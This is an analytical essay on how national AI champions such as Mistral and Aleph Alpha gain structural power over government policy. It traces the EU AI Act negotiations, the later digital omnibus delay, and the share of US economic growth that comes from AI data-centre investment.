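# The structural power of national AI champions over their governments' AI policy

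## What structural power is and how it differs from lobbying

In late 2023, France and Germany resisted binding EU rules on foundation models (large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses), citing the prospects of two very small companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Companies of that size employ few people and pay little tax, so it is not obvious how they influenced two of the EU's largest member states.

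Research on business and politics distinguishes two kinds of power. A firm has instrumental power when it gains influence through deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donating to campaigns or hiring former officials. It has structural power when officials depend on it for something they fear losing, such as investment, jobs or security, and this influence exists whether or not the firm asks for anything. The distinction matters for national champions, companies that a government favours because it expects their success to serve the nation. A government that has picked a champion has something to lose even before the champion starts lobbying.

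Some writers on AI use the terms more broadly. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) counts a firm's market dominance as structural power, because dominance lets the firm set agendas, and adds a "discursive" power to shape what people want. The narrower sense suits the study of champions better because it identifies a particular thing that officials fear losing. That thing need not be a factory. The paper quotes a 2024 French government commission as saying that the country's lag in AI undermined its sovereignty. A government that believes this can come to depend on a company even if it has almost no employees.

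### From investment to votes

The political scientist Charles Lindblom set out the basic mechanism in *Politics and Markets* (1977), which Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* explains at length. In a market economy, private firms decide how much to invest, where to build and whom to hire. A government cannot order them to do any of this and can only offer inducements. Yet unemployment, inflation and slow growth bring governments down. An official who understands the job will therefore defer to business on matters that affect investment. Lindblom stressed that such an official "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" into it.

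Blokland's example is the Tesla car factory in Brandenburg, a German state of about 2.5 million people. Tesla planned to start with 12,000 employees, and the project required new zoning plans, clearing a 300-hectare forest and moving a railway station two kilometres. Politicians in neighbouring Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, which had failed to attract the factory, blamed one another. But deference to Tesla had limits. The company had meant to begin production in July 2021, yet at the start of 2022 it still had no final building permit because environmental tests and citizens' appeals were under way.

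The sociologist Fred Block examined the same dependence from the state's side in a 1977 essay, republished by Jacobin as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. Whatever their ideology, people who run a state need a reasonable level of economic activity, because tax revenue and borrowing depend on it and voters desert governments that preside over slumps. Investors therefore hold a veto over policy, and they can exercise it without meaning to. Each firm judges its own prospects, including the political climate, and invests less if it dislikes them. Block called the sum of these judgments business confidence. He regarded lobbying as "icing on the cake" because business confidence can fall without any coordination.

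The veto Block describes belongs to investors as a group, but a national champion is a single firm. If one AI developer cancels a project, the direct effect on a large economy is small. The argument applies to a champion only where officials regard it as hard to replace.

*How does business power operate?*, by Babic and three co-authors, breaks structural power into relations between two parties at a time, which lets readers check the argument link by link. A firm has power over its workers because it can dismiss them. Workers are also voters, who have power over the government because they can remove it. Together, these relations give the firm power over the government without any contact between the two. A firm's exit option, meaning its ability to move, withhold or cancel investment if it dislikes a country's rules, adds a relation between the firm and another jurisdiction. The media add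 another, since a firm can use them to reach voters. In lobbying, the firm acts on the government directly. Recessions, wars and epidemics can strengthen or weaken any of these links.

A start-up with few employees has almost no structural power through its workers. Any structural power it has must come from something else, such as the possibility that it will relocate or officials' hopes for what it will become.

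### What officials believe

A simple decision rule, offered here as an illustration, shows how much hangs on belief. Let B be the benefit of a proposed regulation, G the value of what the firm brings to the country, and p the amount by which officials think the regulation lowers the chance of getting it. The government drops the regulation when

p × G > B

Suppose a regulation is worth B = 1.5 to officials, and they would lose G = 10, in the same unit, if the firm left. Let p be the amount by which the regulation raises the chance that the firm leaves. Officials who believe p is 0.2 expect to lose 2, which is more than the regulation is worth, so they drop it. If p is really 0.05, the expected loss is only 0.5 and they should have kept it. The threshold is B/G, here 0.15, and anything that moves officials' belief across it changes the policy, even if nothing about the firm has changed. A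 firm may well leave anyway, for cheaper electricity or richer investors, but that gives officials no reason to drop the regulation unless the regulation makes leaving more likely.

Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, treats beliefs of this kind as central to structural power. If policymakers do not expect a reform to hurt investment, structural power is weak or irrelevant to their decisions. Even expert economists disagree about such effects, so policymakers' beliefs can vary widely. Businesses regularly warn that reforms will hurt investment. Policymakers do not always believe them, but are more likely to when the firms have media access, technical expertise or close relationships with them. Lobbying can also make officials worry about investment when they did not before.

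In the decision rule, lobbying raises officials' estimate of p, which firms have good reason to exaggerate. Firms know their own plans better than officials do. A government that gives way also never observes what the firm would have done under the regulation, so experience does little to correct the mistake. Firms can also exaggerate G, which is one way for a tiny firm to have a large influence. If officials believe that a start-up could one day be worth 40 to the country instead of 10, the tipping point falls to 0.0375, and a true p of 0.05 is then enough for the government to drop the regulation.

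The two kinds of power are thus hard to separate in practice. In *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018) use the Obama administration's record to argue that scholars have overrated donations and lobbying, and that a hint of falling business confidence, or talk about job creation, was sometimes enough to shape policy. But an executive who warns that a law will drive investment abroad is taking deliberate political action, and the warning influences officials only because they already depend on the investment. In a longer article, Fairfield concludes that either kind of power can shape policy when it is strong, and that business influence is more extensive and more consistent when both are strong.

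### When business loses

The main objection to the idea of structural power is that companies often lose political fights. Culpepper and Thelen (2019) recall in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* that the political scientist David Vogel found the concept inadequate in 1987 because the evidence did not show business getting its way always and everywhere. If dependence on investors constrained governments as tightly as Lindblom and Block implied, companies should rarely lose.

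Block had already given part of an answer. The investors' veto fails in major wars, when governments control capital flows and military production keeps the economy busy, and in deep depressions, when so little investment is left that the threat of losing more has no force. This explains investors' defeats in exceptional periods but not in ordinary times.

Hacker and Pierson (2002) argue in *Business Power and Social Policy* that disinvestment is a signal to governments but does not dictate what they do. The prospect of disinvestment can put a problem on the agenda or rule out some options. Which of the remaining options a government picks depends on instrumental power, such as lobbying. On this view, structural power might explain why a government starts to consider softer regulation, while lobbying explains which version it chooses.

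Culpepper's *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (2015) recasts structural power as mutual dependence between business and the state. Culpepper's *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (2016) gives the example of large banks. Governments rescued them after 2008 because their collapse would have wrecked national economies, but banks that earn most of their money in the United States also depend on the goodwill of American regulators. The same should hold for AI champions. A company that depends on contracts or subsidies from its home state cannot easily threaten to leave.

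Culpepper has also stressed salience, the amount of attention the public pays to an issue. Business tends to do best when few people are watching, since officials otherwise have to weigh voters' wishes directly. Fairfield found this pattern in Chile, where student protests in 2011 and 2012 broke an implicit business veto over taxation and opened the way to a major reform in 2014. But nobody mobilised in favour of the bill while the government was negotiating it, and business won concessions on core provisions.

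*Structural Power without the Structure* (Kalaitzake, 2022) argues that these refinements lead researchers to lose sight of class and of what all the outcomes have in common, because they treat structural power as a variable that explains why one bank or country did better than another. The newer work explains who wins within the limits on every government's choices, while the older work explains the limits themselves. The criticism has some force for AI policy, where disputes are usually about how strictly to regulate champions and seldom about whether a country should have any. But a claim about options that never come up is very hard to test against rival explanations, and the newer version is more useful for studying disputes over particular laws.

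A Dutch case from 2017 and 2018, which Babic and his co-authors traced in detail, provides a good test of structural power. Large companies, including Shell and Unilever, had pressed since at least 2007 for an end to the Dutch tax on dividends, without success. The Labour Party, which opposed the idea, sat in some of the coalitions, and the one cabinet that might have been willing took office during a financial crisis and could not afford it. In October 2017 a new centre-right coalition under Mark Rutte announced that it would abolish the tax, though none of its parties had proposed this in an election platform. The new cabinet was friendlier to business than its predecessor, and Unilever had also gained bargaining power because it now planned to merge its Dutch and British companies into one, with a single headquarters in one of the two countries.

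Rutte defended the abolition for a year. The government's own planning bureau saw no benefit for employment. Rutte conceded the effect would hardly show up in its models, but said he believed in it "to my innermost fibers". The estimated cost rose from €1.4 billion to €1.9 billion, and public support fell from 25 per cent in November 2017 to 13 per cent the following September. On 5 October 2018, a shareholder revolt ended Unilever's plan to settle in Rotterdam. The government announced within hours that it would reconsider, and dropped the measure a few days later.

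Here the government was offering a tax cut rather than giving up a regulation, but the arithmetic is similar. A year of hostile attention made the policy harder to defend but didn't change it, and the government dropped it when p × G fell to zero for the firm that mattered most. Public attention may have been necessary to the outcome, but it was plainly not sufficient. Lobbying had gone on for a decade with varying results, so it cannot explain the timing by itself. It probably does explain why keeping a headquarters came to depend on this particular tax, since the parties had consulted Shell and Unilever during the coalition talks. Rutte let a better chance to drop the policy pass in August, when the cost estimate went up, which is evidence against the suspicion that he was just looking for a respectable way out. The defeat was also incomplete, because the government promised other, less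 contentious corporate tax breaks instead.

### Platform power

Some technology companies have influence that does not depend on threatening to disinvest. Culpepper and Thelen call it platform power and trace it to consumers' attachment to services that have become part of daily life. Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, and nobody expects them to stop investing in their platforms because of an unfavorable regulation. Politicians hesitate to regulate these companies because many voters use their services and would resent anyone who interfered with them.

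This support can vanish quickly. Culpepper and Thelen expect it to fail when an issue sets users against the company, or when events lead people to think as citizens rather than customers. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data through the big platforms. The European Parliament was already working on a data protection law, and public anger helped to strengthen it. In 2018, Facebook users learned from the Cambridge Analytica scandal how freely their data had been shared. In one poll after the scandal, 56 per cent of American adults named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least, and California soon passed a sweeping online privacy law.

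A company whose influence rests on investment usually prefers to meet regulators in private, while a popular platform may gain by publicly appealing to its users for support against the regulator. A national champion can have a great deal of structural power and hardly any platform power. If it sells models mainly to businesses and ministries, it has no large group of users to mobilise, so a government that gives way to it must have a reason other than pressure from users.

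### Telling structural power from lobbying

Structural power is hard to observe, as a recent attempt to map industry influence on AI regulation illustrates. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that enable companies to capture regulation and looked for them in 100 news articles. They drew 25 articles at random from a set collected by experts. The other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the British period also included the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The final count was 249 instances, and only 11 articles showed no capture.

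The counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection and 3 per cent of the Reuters reports, but the gap reflects what news agencies cover more than how often companies lobby. Arguments that served to justify capture appeared in 49 articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest.

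Birhane and colleagues do not claim that any of these mechanisms caused a regulatory outcome, and their categories leave out much of structural power. The closest category is economic coercion of government, which they restricted to explicit threats. One annotator had applied it to a partnership between Mistral and the German defence start-up Helsing, which the press had described as a bid for stronger ties with the German government, but the stricter definition excluded it. Another category covers governments that adopt the industry's framing, whatever their reason. Lobbyists may have persuaded the minister, or the minister may fear losing investment or may have already held that view. News outlets such as Reuters would also miss an official quietly leaving a clause out of a draft for fear of harming a champion.

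Interviews also lean towards visible activity. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts how industry influences AI policy in the United States. The experts most often named agenda-setting (in 15 interviews) and advocacy (in 13), both of which are largely deliberate.

Case studies can get closer to the officials' reasoning. But, as Hacker and Pierson pointed out, a researcher may infer that a company's power caused an outcome just because the company wanted it. Four questions help guard against this mistake.

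If policy changed before the firm lobbied, or without any lobbying, that firm's lobbying cannot be the cause. Evidence that the firm did lobby proves much less, because large companies lobby on nearly everything and officials may have feared the loss anyway.

One way to distinguish structural power from lobbying is to ask whether the firm had a credible exit option. The Dutch case is informative because Unilever gained and then lost its bargaining position while the lobbying and the public hostility continued. The test is harder to apply to small champions, because a start-up with nowhere to go may still worry officials if it could fail or sell itself to a foreign buyer. The government then depends on the firm even though the firm has no threat to make.

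One test of structural power is whether officials cited the government's dependence on the company. Structural power works through what officials believe, so it ought to show up in what they say and write. Internal memos are better evidence than speeches, since a minister can publicly invoke jobs or technological independence to justify a decision made for other reasons.

A government may oppose a regulation for reasons other than dependence on a champion. It may think the text is bad, dislike regulation in general, or want to keep a power for itself. These motives usually coexist with dependence, often in the same official. The best evidence comes from cases in which only the dependence or only the other motives changed.

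## How France and Germany defended Mistral and Aleph Alpha in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no rules for foundation models. It regulated AI by use, banning a few practices and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A model with thousands of possible uses did not fit this scheme well, and the success of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the regulation of such models one of the most contested parts of the law.

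### From Parliament's proposal to the December deal

The European Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, included a new Article 28b that placed duties on every provider of a foundation model, regardless of how the model was used. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, providers would have had to describe to the authorities the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models would also have had to disclose that their output was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

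Parliament then negotiated with the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, in closed talks known as trilogues, and a deal seemed close. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) reports that on 24 October the negotiators moved towards a tiered approach that reserved the strictest duties for the most powerful models, most of which were not European. On 5 November Spain, which held the Council presidency, presented a draft that would require all providers to document their models' performance and limits and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks and face audits.

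The talks broke down four days later, on 9 November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper, summarised in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish technical data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches.

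The next day, the Commission offered a compromise that kept the two tiers but relied on non-binding codes of practice and did not mention sanctions. Negotiators reached a final deal in December, after about 36 hours of talks.

### What the law requires

The final Act calls foundation models general-purpose AI models. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, including on training and testing. They must also give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Free and open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties, but their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

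The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, points out that this presumption works in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a provider above it can argue that its model is not that risky. Article 55 gives providers of systemic-risk models four further duties:

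- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

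A common approximation shows how high the threshold was in 2023. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, or word fragment, of training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations,

about a twelfth of the threshold. In early 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) believed that only GPT-4 exceeded it. The threshold thus spared both European champions at first, but a European company that catches up with its American rivals will cross it.

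| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three-country paper | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for all models | Risk assessment and transparency | Data sheets under a code of conduct | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary |
| Extra duties | For generative models | None | For models with systemic risk |
| Enforcement | Binding law | Sanctions only after repeated breaches | Binding law with fines |

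The three governments lost on the main point, since the Act contains binding rules for models and authorities need not wait for repeated breaches. They did get lighter duties for most models than Parliament had wanted in June, and providers can rely on codes of practice to show that they comply. Evaluations that developers can run themselves also replaced the audits in the Spanish draft. But Mistral and Aleph Alpha were not responsible for all of the dilution, because Parliament had already accepted tiers in October, before the three governments revolted, and Google, Microsoft and the US government had all pushed to weaken independent checks.

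Both companies were content with the result. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said the current version was fine. The late changes may have removed the danger, or the companies may have exaggerated it. Exaggeration is plausible because the final text kept much of the Spanish draft.

### Models or uses

There were reasonable arguments for regulating uses instead of models. The three governments argued that the risks lie in applications rather than in the technology. The same model can write advertisements or rank job applicants, and only the second use can unfairly deny someone a job. Developers cannot foresee every use of their models, and the fixed costs of compliance are a greater burden for a start-up than for Google.

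Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) takes the opposite view, arguing that flaws in a model can spread to every product companies build on it, and that the three-country paper would have moved compliance costs from a few developers to thousands of small businesses and public agencies. The argument is strong when the flaws arise in training, because a small business can hardly detect such flaws, let alone repair them.

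The French and German governments' position is hard to explain as ordinary economic self-interest. Both countries had far more companies that would use foundation models than built them, and the leading developers were American. Strict duties on developers would have protected many domestic firms, and the burden would have fallen largely on foreign ones.

### What the governments stood to lose

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, though he later withdrew the threat.

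The European companies had much less to withdraw. Mistral, founded in April 2023, had about 22 employees. Aleph Alpha's revenue that year was below €1 million, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The German news site Aussiedlerbote also puts revenue below €1 million, based on the company's balance sheet, and reports a loss of about €18.9 million.

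The French and German governments feared losing the chance of a future European supplier that could compete with OpenAI and Google. Cédric O, a former French minister who had become an adviser to Mistral, wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European large language models from emerging, a warning that did not depend on Mistral threatening to leave.

In the decision rule, nearly all of G was a forecast. On 6 November 2023, three days before the talks broke down, Aleph Alpha (2023) announced that it had raised more than 500 million US dollars. Its group accounts, *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, show capital reserves of only €138.5 million at the end of 2024, which suggests that most of the money had not arrived as equity. Yet later in November 2023, Kohn and van Neerven cited the $500 million as a sign that European companies were gaining ground.

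### Lobbying, dependence and industrial strategy

The companies lobbied hard. Much of the evidence for this comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence but draw partly on official documents. As secretary of state in 2022, O said that "we need more regulation". A year later he helped initiate an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. He and Mensch also sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another start-up, Dust, wrote after a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and heard the state announce a policy based on it the next.

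In Germany, Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. In August, its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at a retreat. The company's lobbying papers argued that the law should regulate applications and not models, which became the German position. Microsoft had already made this argument to the Commission in March.

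Aleph Alpha got 12 high-level meetings because ministers wanted to meet it, not because it spent heavily on lobbying. In the *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, the company reported spending between €30,001 and €40,000 on lobbying in 2023, with the equivalent of 0.35 full-time employees. It could use the meetings to supply ministers with arguments.

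The order of events in Berlin is weak evidence for the same conclusion. In April 2023, an internal memo at Habeck's ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the media were covering it widely. Aleph Alpha registered as a lobbyist only on 17 August, listing the AI Act as one of its subjects (Bundestag, 2023). But the company may have lobbied before it registered, and the memo is about publicity, not regulation. The memo is evidence that officials wanted to be associated with AI, which is not quite the same as fearing the loss of a supplier.

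That fear is clearer in politicians' public statements. After a meeting with French and Italian officials and industry in October, Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". In a speech in Toulouse on 11 December, just after the deal, Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, and noted that Britain would have no such rules for foundation models. These are only public statements, but they match what the theory of structural power predicts.

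The governments may also have been following their own industrial strategies. *Negotiating the EU AI Act* (Haziyev, 2025), a University of Vienna master's thesis, draws on legislative texts, national strategies and public statements. It traces France's position to its centralised state and long-standing wish for strategic autonomy, which led it to cultivate European champions. It attributes Germany's more cautious approach, which emphasised legal clarity and proportionate rules for high-risk applications, to a coordinated market economy, a federal structure and a debate centred on ethics.

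This explains why French officials were so receptive to Mistral, but not why they changed their minds. In 2022, when France held the Council presidency, the Council extended some obligations to general-purpose AI that might be used in high-risk systems. A presidency has to broker compromises, so the text may not reflect what France wanted, but together with O's remarks that year it suggests that the French tradition did not require France to oppose such rules. The thesis also explains why France and Germany differed better than it explains why they signed the same paper. Italy's signature is hard to explain by the influence of national champions, because Italy had no developer of comparable standing.

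Between 2022 and late 2023, ChatGPT made foundation models look valuable, and France and Germany gained companies that they could imagine as European rivals to OpenAI. Lobbying grew over the same months, so timing alone cannot separate its effect from that of dependence. Most likely, the governments already wanted a European supplier, and the companies persuaded them that the rules would deprive them of one.

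France and Germany stopped short of blocking the Act, however. Genna notes that four member states can be enough to block a law in the Council, so France, Germany and Italy needed only one ally. Some governments discussed reopening the talks, but the member states' ambassadors approved the Act on 2 February 2024. Rejecting the rules for models by then would have put the whole Act at risk, and the possible harm to two start-ups did not justify that risk.

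### What became of the champions

In February 2024, before Parliament had given its final approval, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft invested €15 million and agreed to distribute Mistral's models on its servers. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory reports this suspicion but offers no proof. Even without a hidden arrangement, the deal weakened the case for sparing Mistral to protect technological independence. A young AI company needs a great deal of computing power, and American firms were the obvious suppliers.

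Mistral has nevertheless become the financial success that Paris hoped for. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of about €21 billion, in a round led by the South Korean company Samsung. Euronews' *Mistral AI lève un montant record de 3 milliards d'euros* (2026) describes the round as a record for European technology. The French government now holds an indirect stake, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), although Mistral's technology still lags behind that of its American and Chinese competitors. The stake gives the state another reason to regulate Mistral lightly, since strict rules could lower the stake's value. It may also give the state some influence over the company.

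In November 2026 a moderator at a conference in California called Mistral "sort of a personal project of Macron's". Mensch denied it, saying Macron had been "very helpful" in the same way that the US president promotes American technology. He expected European support to continue whoever won the French presidential election in April 2027. Many Europeans had become more worried about depending on American AI after the US government briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June. Mistral's influence should survive a victory by Marine Le Pen, who leads the polls, if it rests on France's need for a supplier, but it may not if it rests on personal ties to Macron's circle.

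Aleph Alpha, by contrast, began to shift in 2024, before the Act's rules for models applied, from building frontier models to software that helps organisations use AI. Its revenue rose to €31.0 million in 2024 and €41.5 million in 2025, but its loss grew from €2.1 million to €34.1 million. On 16 September 2026 it signed a merger agreement with the Canadian AI company Cohere. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the combined firm will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. A source familiar with the deal described it as a purchase by Cohere, the larger company. The Schwarz Group, a German retailer and Aleph Alpha shareholder, has pledged €500 million. The deal still needs regulatory approval.

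Cohere (2026) promises to invest in both countries and to adopt governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty, so Germany may keep much of what it wanted, including research jobs in Heidelberg and an alternative to American suppliers. But the independent German model developer that Berlin defended in 2023 no longer exists, and EU regulation is unlikely to be the main reason. In the decision rule, p was probably small. A government that shapes a law around a start-up's business plan may find that the company has changed direction before the law takes effect.

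### The delay of the AI Act

The companies kept campaigning after the Act was adopted. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to suspend key obligations for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models for two years. The Commission refused at first. On 18 November, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules only.

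The Commission proposed its "digital omnibus" on AI the next day. Parliament and the Council did not agree on it in April 2026 but did in May, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. Regulation 2026/1744 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

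The omnibus is now law, and it delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The legislators also banned certain sexual deepfakes and left the rules for general-purpose models in place. The general-purpose rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

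This outcome suggests that champions do not dictate EU policy. In 2023 France and Germany had argued for regulating uses of AI rather than models. Three years later, the EU has postponed much of its regulation of uses, while its rules for models apply in full. Mistral had asked for a pause for model developers and did not get it. The delay mainly helps the many companies that build or use high-risk systems.

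The delay also had a practical reason. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies need to comply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The first of these standards came out only in October 2026. In a policy paper, Mistral AI asks the EU to make such standards a precondition for applying new rules, a request that people without an AI champion's interests could also find reasonable. Concern about competitiveness mattered too. Raposo, who thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that supporters of the omnibus spoke of "protecting Europe's competitiveness", but considers the changes "more cosmetic than real".

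### Champions on opposite sides

National champions do not all want the same rules. In September 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that failed to meet its safety standards. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed the American debate as "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026). He agreed that companies need systems to contain AI agents, and Mistral supplies its customers with tools to monitor theirs. But Mistral had no plans to slow down, and Mensch expected its next model to narrow the gap with the American companies considerably.

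His position suits Mistral because the company is behind. Mistral can catch up if only the leaders slow down, but a binding limit on everyone could keep it behind. France has a similar interest, because a general slowdown might prolong its dependence on American models. Even a French government that shared Amodei's fears would therefore have reason to oppose a general slowdown.

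## How data-centre investment and growth give AI firms leverage

Mistral and Aleph Alpha had little investment to withhold in 2023. The large American AI companies and their partners, however, spend so much on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run their models, that the spending shows up in national growth figures. Governments can depend on this spending in two ways. The US government has reason to fear a general fall in AI spending, which could slow the whole economy, and this fear protects the industry as a whole. A government may also want a particular project that could go to another country or never happen, which helps the firm choosing the site.

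### AI's share of American growth

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from 3.4 per cent. Brown (2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*) attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment fuelled by AI. The first estimate already showed investment in computers and related equipment rising at a rate of 37.4 per cent (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

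Official statistics do not report AI separately, so economists add up the growth contributions of the categories that include it. Each contribution is roughly the category's share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. If investment in computers made up 1 per cent of GDP and grew by 37.4 per cent, it would contribute about 0.37 percentage points to GDP growth. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) applies this method to software, data centres, power facilities and computers, with a small correction for compounding.

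The three economists, who work at the Federal Reserve, then subtract net imports of computers and parts, because US GDP measures domestic production and so excludes a server made in Taiwan. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported servers, investment rises by $100 million, net exports fall by $60 million and GDP rises by $40 million. Households also buy imported computers, so the economists multiply the import figure by the share of capital goods in imports of capital and consumer goods.

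GDP calculations subtract imports because the investment figure has already counted them, so the subtraction does not mean that imports shrink the economy. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites an estimate that imported AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off U.S. growth in the third quarter, and concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back. That doesn't follow, because the same equipment also adds to investment or inventories.

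How much AI spending adds to growth depends heavily on imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports Fed economists' estimates that AI spending contributed 0.75 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025, but that imports offset 0.61 points. They put the net contribution in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.73 points, about a third of the 2.1 per cent growth. According to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), investment in computers and software and imports of AI-related hardware roughly cancelled out in the third quarter. That calculation leaves out data-centre construction, which is mostly domestic work.

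Politicians tend to quote larger numbers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Donald Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, put AI's share of growth in the first quarter at 75 per cent. Bove (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, gets a similar figure by adding up investment in information-processing equipment, software and research, which contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2 per cent growth. This method ignores imports and includes much investment that has little to do with AI. Estimates for 2025 differ even more. Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* quotes the Harvard economist Jason Furman's figure of 92 per cent for the first half of the year, and the view of Goldman Sachs's chief economist that AI contributed "basically zero" over the whole year.

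In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley measures growth over a full year to even out the quarterly swings. For the second quarter of 2026, AI accounts for half of all growth by his broadest measure and 36 per cent by his preferred one, which subtracts imports.

| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
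| Sacks | First quarter of 2026 | No | 75% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | About 35% |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Yes | 36% |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Yes | About zero |

A share of growth can also look alarming just because growth is low. By the latest figures, the economy grew at a rate of 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, so a net contribution of 0.14 points would be 70 per cent of that growth.

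Officials care how much the country would lose if AI investment fell, which the growth shares do not measure. Some other investment would recover. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. But a slump would also lower share prices, and richer households have been spending part of their gains from shares. Knightley estimates that this spending is worth about 0.44 per cent of GDP, though he attributes the whole rise in household financial wealth since the release of ChatGPT to AI.

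### Officials who named the dependence

On 24 November 2025, while still in office, Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards", according to Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025). Marcus, in *A tale of two AI capitalisms*, read the post as preparation for a government bailout of AI companies. Sacks replied the next day that he opposed a bailout and did not think the companies needed one.

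He made the same argument about regulation. Near the end of his time in office, he told lawmakers and technology executives that efforts to slow AI would damage economic growth. In May 2026, after leaving office, he wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy".

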